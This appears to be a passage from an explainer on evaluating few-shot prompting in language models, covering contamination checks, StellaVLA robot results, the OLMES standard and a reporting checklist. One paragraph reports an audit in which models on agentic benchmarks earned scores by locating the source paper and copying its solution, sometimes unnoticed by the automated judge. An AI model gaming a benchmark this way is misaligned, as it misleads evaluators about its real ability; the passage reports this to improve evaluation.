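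Questions beyond the examples' range are often harder, so a lower score on them does not prove that the model copied the examples. The evaluator should also test the model without examples, then compare how much the examples raise its score on questions inside and outside their range. Zhou and colleagues' addition prompt passed a demanding version of this test, because it still far outperformed ordinary examples on sums much longer than any in the prompt.

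Fresh questions need to be as hard as the old ones. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) describes a common way to make them by modifying every item in the original dataset, such as changing the numbers in mathematics problems. A model that has seen only the original dataset should do much better on it than on the modified one.

To find out whether memory inflates the demonstration effect, the evaluator has to compare the gain from examples on old questions, which the model may have seen in training, with the gain on equally hard new ones. If examples raise accuracy from 70% to 85% on the old questions but from 60% to 66% on the new ones, 9 of the 15 points gained on the old questions do not carry over. Contamination can also hide a real effect, because a model that already remembers most of the answers has little left to gain.

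### A robot trained to expect a demonstration

Examples of the wrong task can lower a model's score, so comparing against them can make the right examples look more useful than they are. *StellaVLA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. The paper gave a robot-control model a written instruction and a recording of the same task, with pictures, subgoals and descriptions of each movement. It tested the model on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, with this recording, with no recording, and with a recording of a different task. The last column shows results for a similar model trained without recordings.

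| Success rate on LIBERO | Right recording | No recording | Wrong recording | Model trained without recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks | 99.6% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 97.8% |
| Object tasks | 99.0% | 94.4% | 52.0% | 98.6% |
| Goal tasks | 99.6% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 96.2% |
| Long tasks | 96.8% | 58.2% | 55.0% | 93.8% |
| Average | 98.8% | 62.4% | 44.9% | 96.6% |

On the goal tasks, StellaVLA never succeeded when given a wrong recording, even though the written instruction was still correct. This shows that the model uses the recording's content, because if it needed only the usual layout, a wrong recording should work about as well as the right one.

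The 36.4-point difference between the right recording and none is a poor measure of what a recording adds. For LIBERO, Xu and colleagues included a recording in every training case, so StellaVLA had not trained on prompts without one. The model trained without recordings scored 96.6%, only 2.2 points below StellaVLA's best score.

That small lead has two possible causes, because StellaVLA was also trained to describe its movements in words. A version without this extra training scored 97.6%, so the recordings account for about one point of the lead. They helped much more on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position. The same version scored 86.9% there, compared with 75.0% for the model trained without recordings.

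Training for many chat models probably included few-shot prompts, but it also included plenty of prompts without examples. A model like StellaVLA was trained on only one of these kinds, so the fair baseline is a separate model trained on the other kind.

### What a report has to state

Evaluators can use the same number of examples but test a model in different ways. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) cites two published results for Llama-3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Both used 25 examples, but one score was 60.2% and the other was 78.6%. For the lower score, the evaluators compared the probabilities of the answer texts without showing the model the list of options. For the higher score, the model saw lettered options and chose a letter.

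OLMES is a standard meant to prevent such confusion. It fixes the wording, the scoring rules and five hand-picked examples with balanced labels for each task. It tests each model with both question forms and keeps the better score, because weak models often cannot handle lettered options. The original version covers only base models and multiple-choice questions, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies the same principles to tasks with written answers.

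A standard prompt makes scores comparable, but it can still inflate all of them in the same way. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of models working on 15 benchmarks of longer tasks, such as research and programming, to check whether a model could earn the score without the intended ability. In Frontier Science, they found a problem in 331 of 494 successful runs, mostly because the model had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The final scores alone would not have revealed this. The true number may be higher, because the automated judge missed 9 of 38 copied solutions in a hand-checked sample.

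Their recommendations are for tests in which models use tools, but they also suit few-shot tests. Together with OLMES and the cases above, they suggest that a report should state:

- the claim that the score is supposed to support
- the complete prompt, including the examples, their order and all instructions
- where the examples came from, and how many labelled questions the evaluator used to choose them
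- whether the examples share a generator, answers or label frequencies with the test questions
- how the scorer reads answers, and how many it could not read
- the score with full format instructions and no examples, and the score from always giving the most common label
- when the questions became public, when the model's training data ends, and the results of any contamination checks
- whether the developers trained the model to expect examples in this form
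- where readers can find the model's full outputs

Most of these checks take little work, because the evaluator already has the prompts and outputs. Writing new questions can be expensive, and a developer may not disclose a model's training data. An evaluator who cannot rule out contamination can still publish the score, but should claim only that the model answers these questions with these examples in the prompt.
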